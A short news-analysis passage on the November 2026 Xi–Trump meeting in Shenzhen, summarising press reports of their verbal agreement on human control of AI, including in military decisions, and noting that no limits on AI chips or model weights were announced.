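The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rules. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

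AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Until both governments publish the same words, this is an oral understanding, like the one on sampling that Washington and Pyongyang later disputed.

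Neither government has announced any limit on AI chips, training or model weights. Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they wanted to limit computing power, they could begin by exchanging lists of their data centres with more than 100,000 chips, since each side can already find most of the other's.
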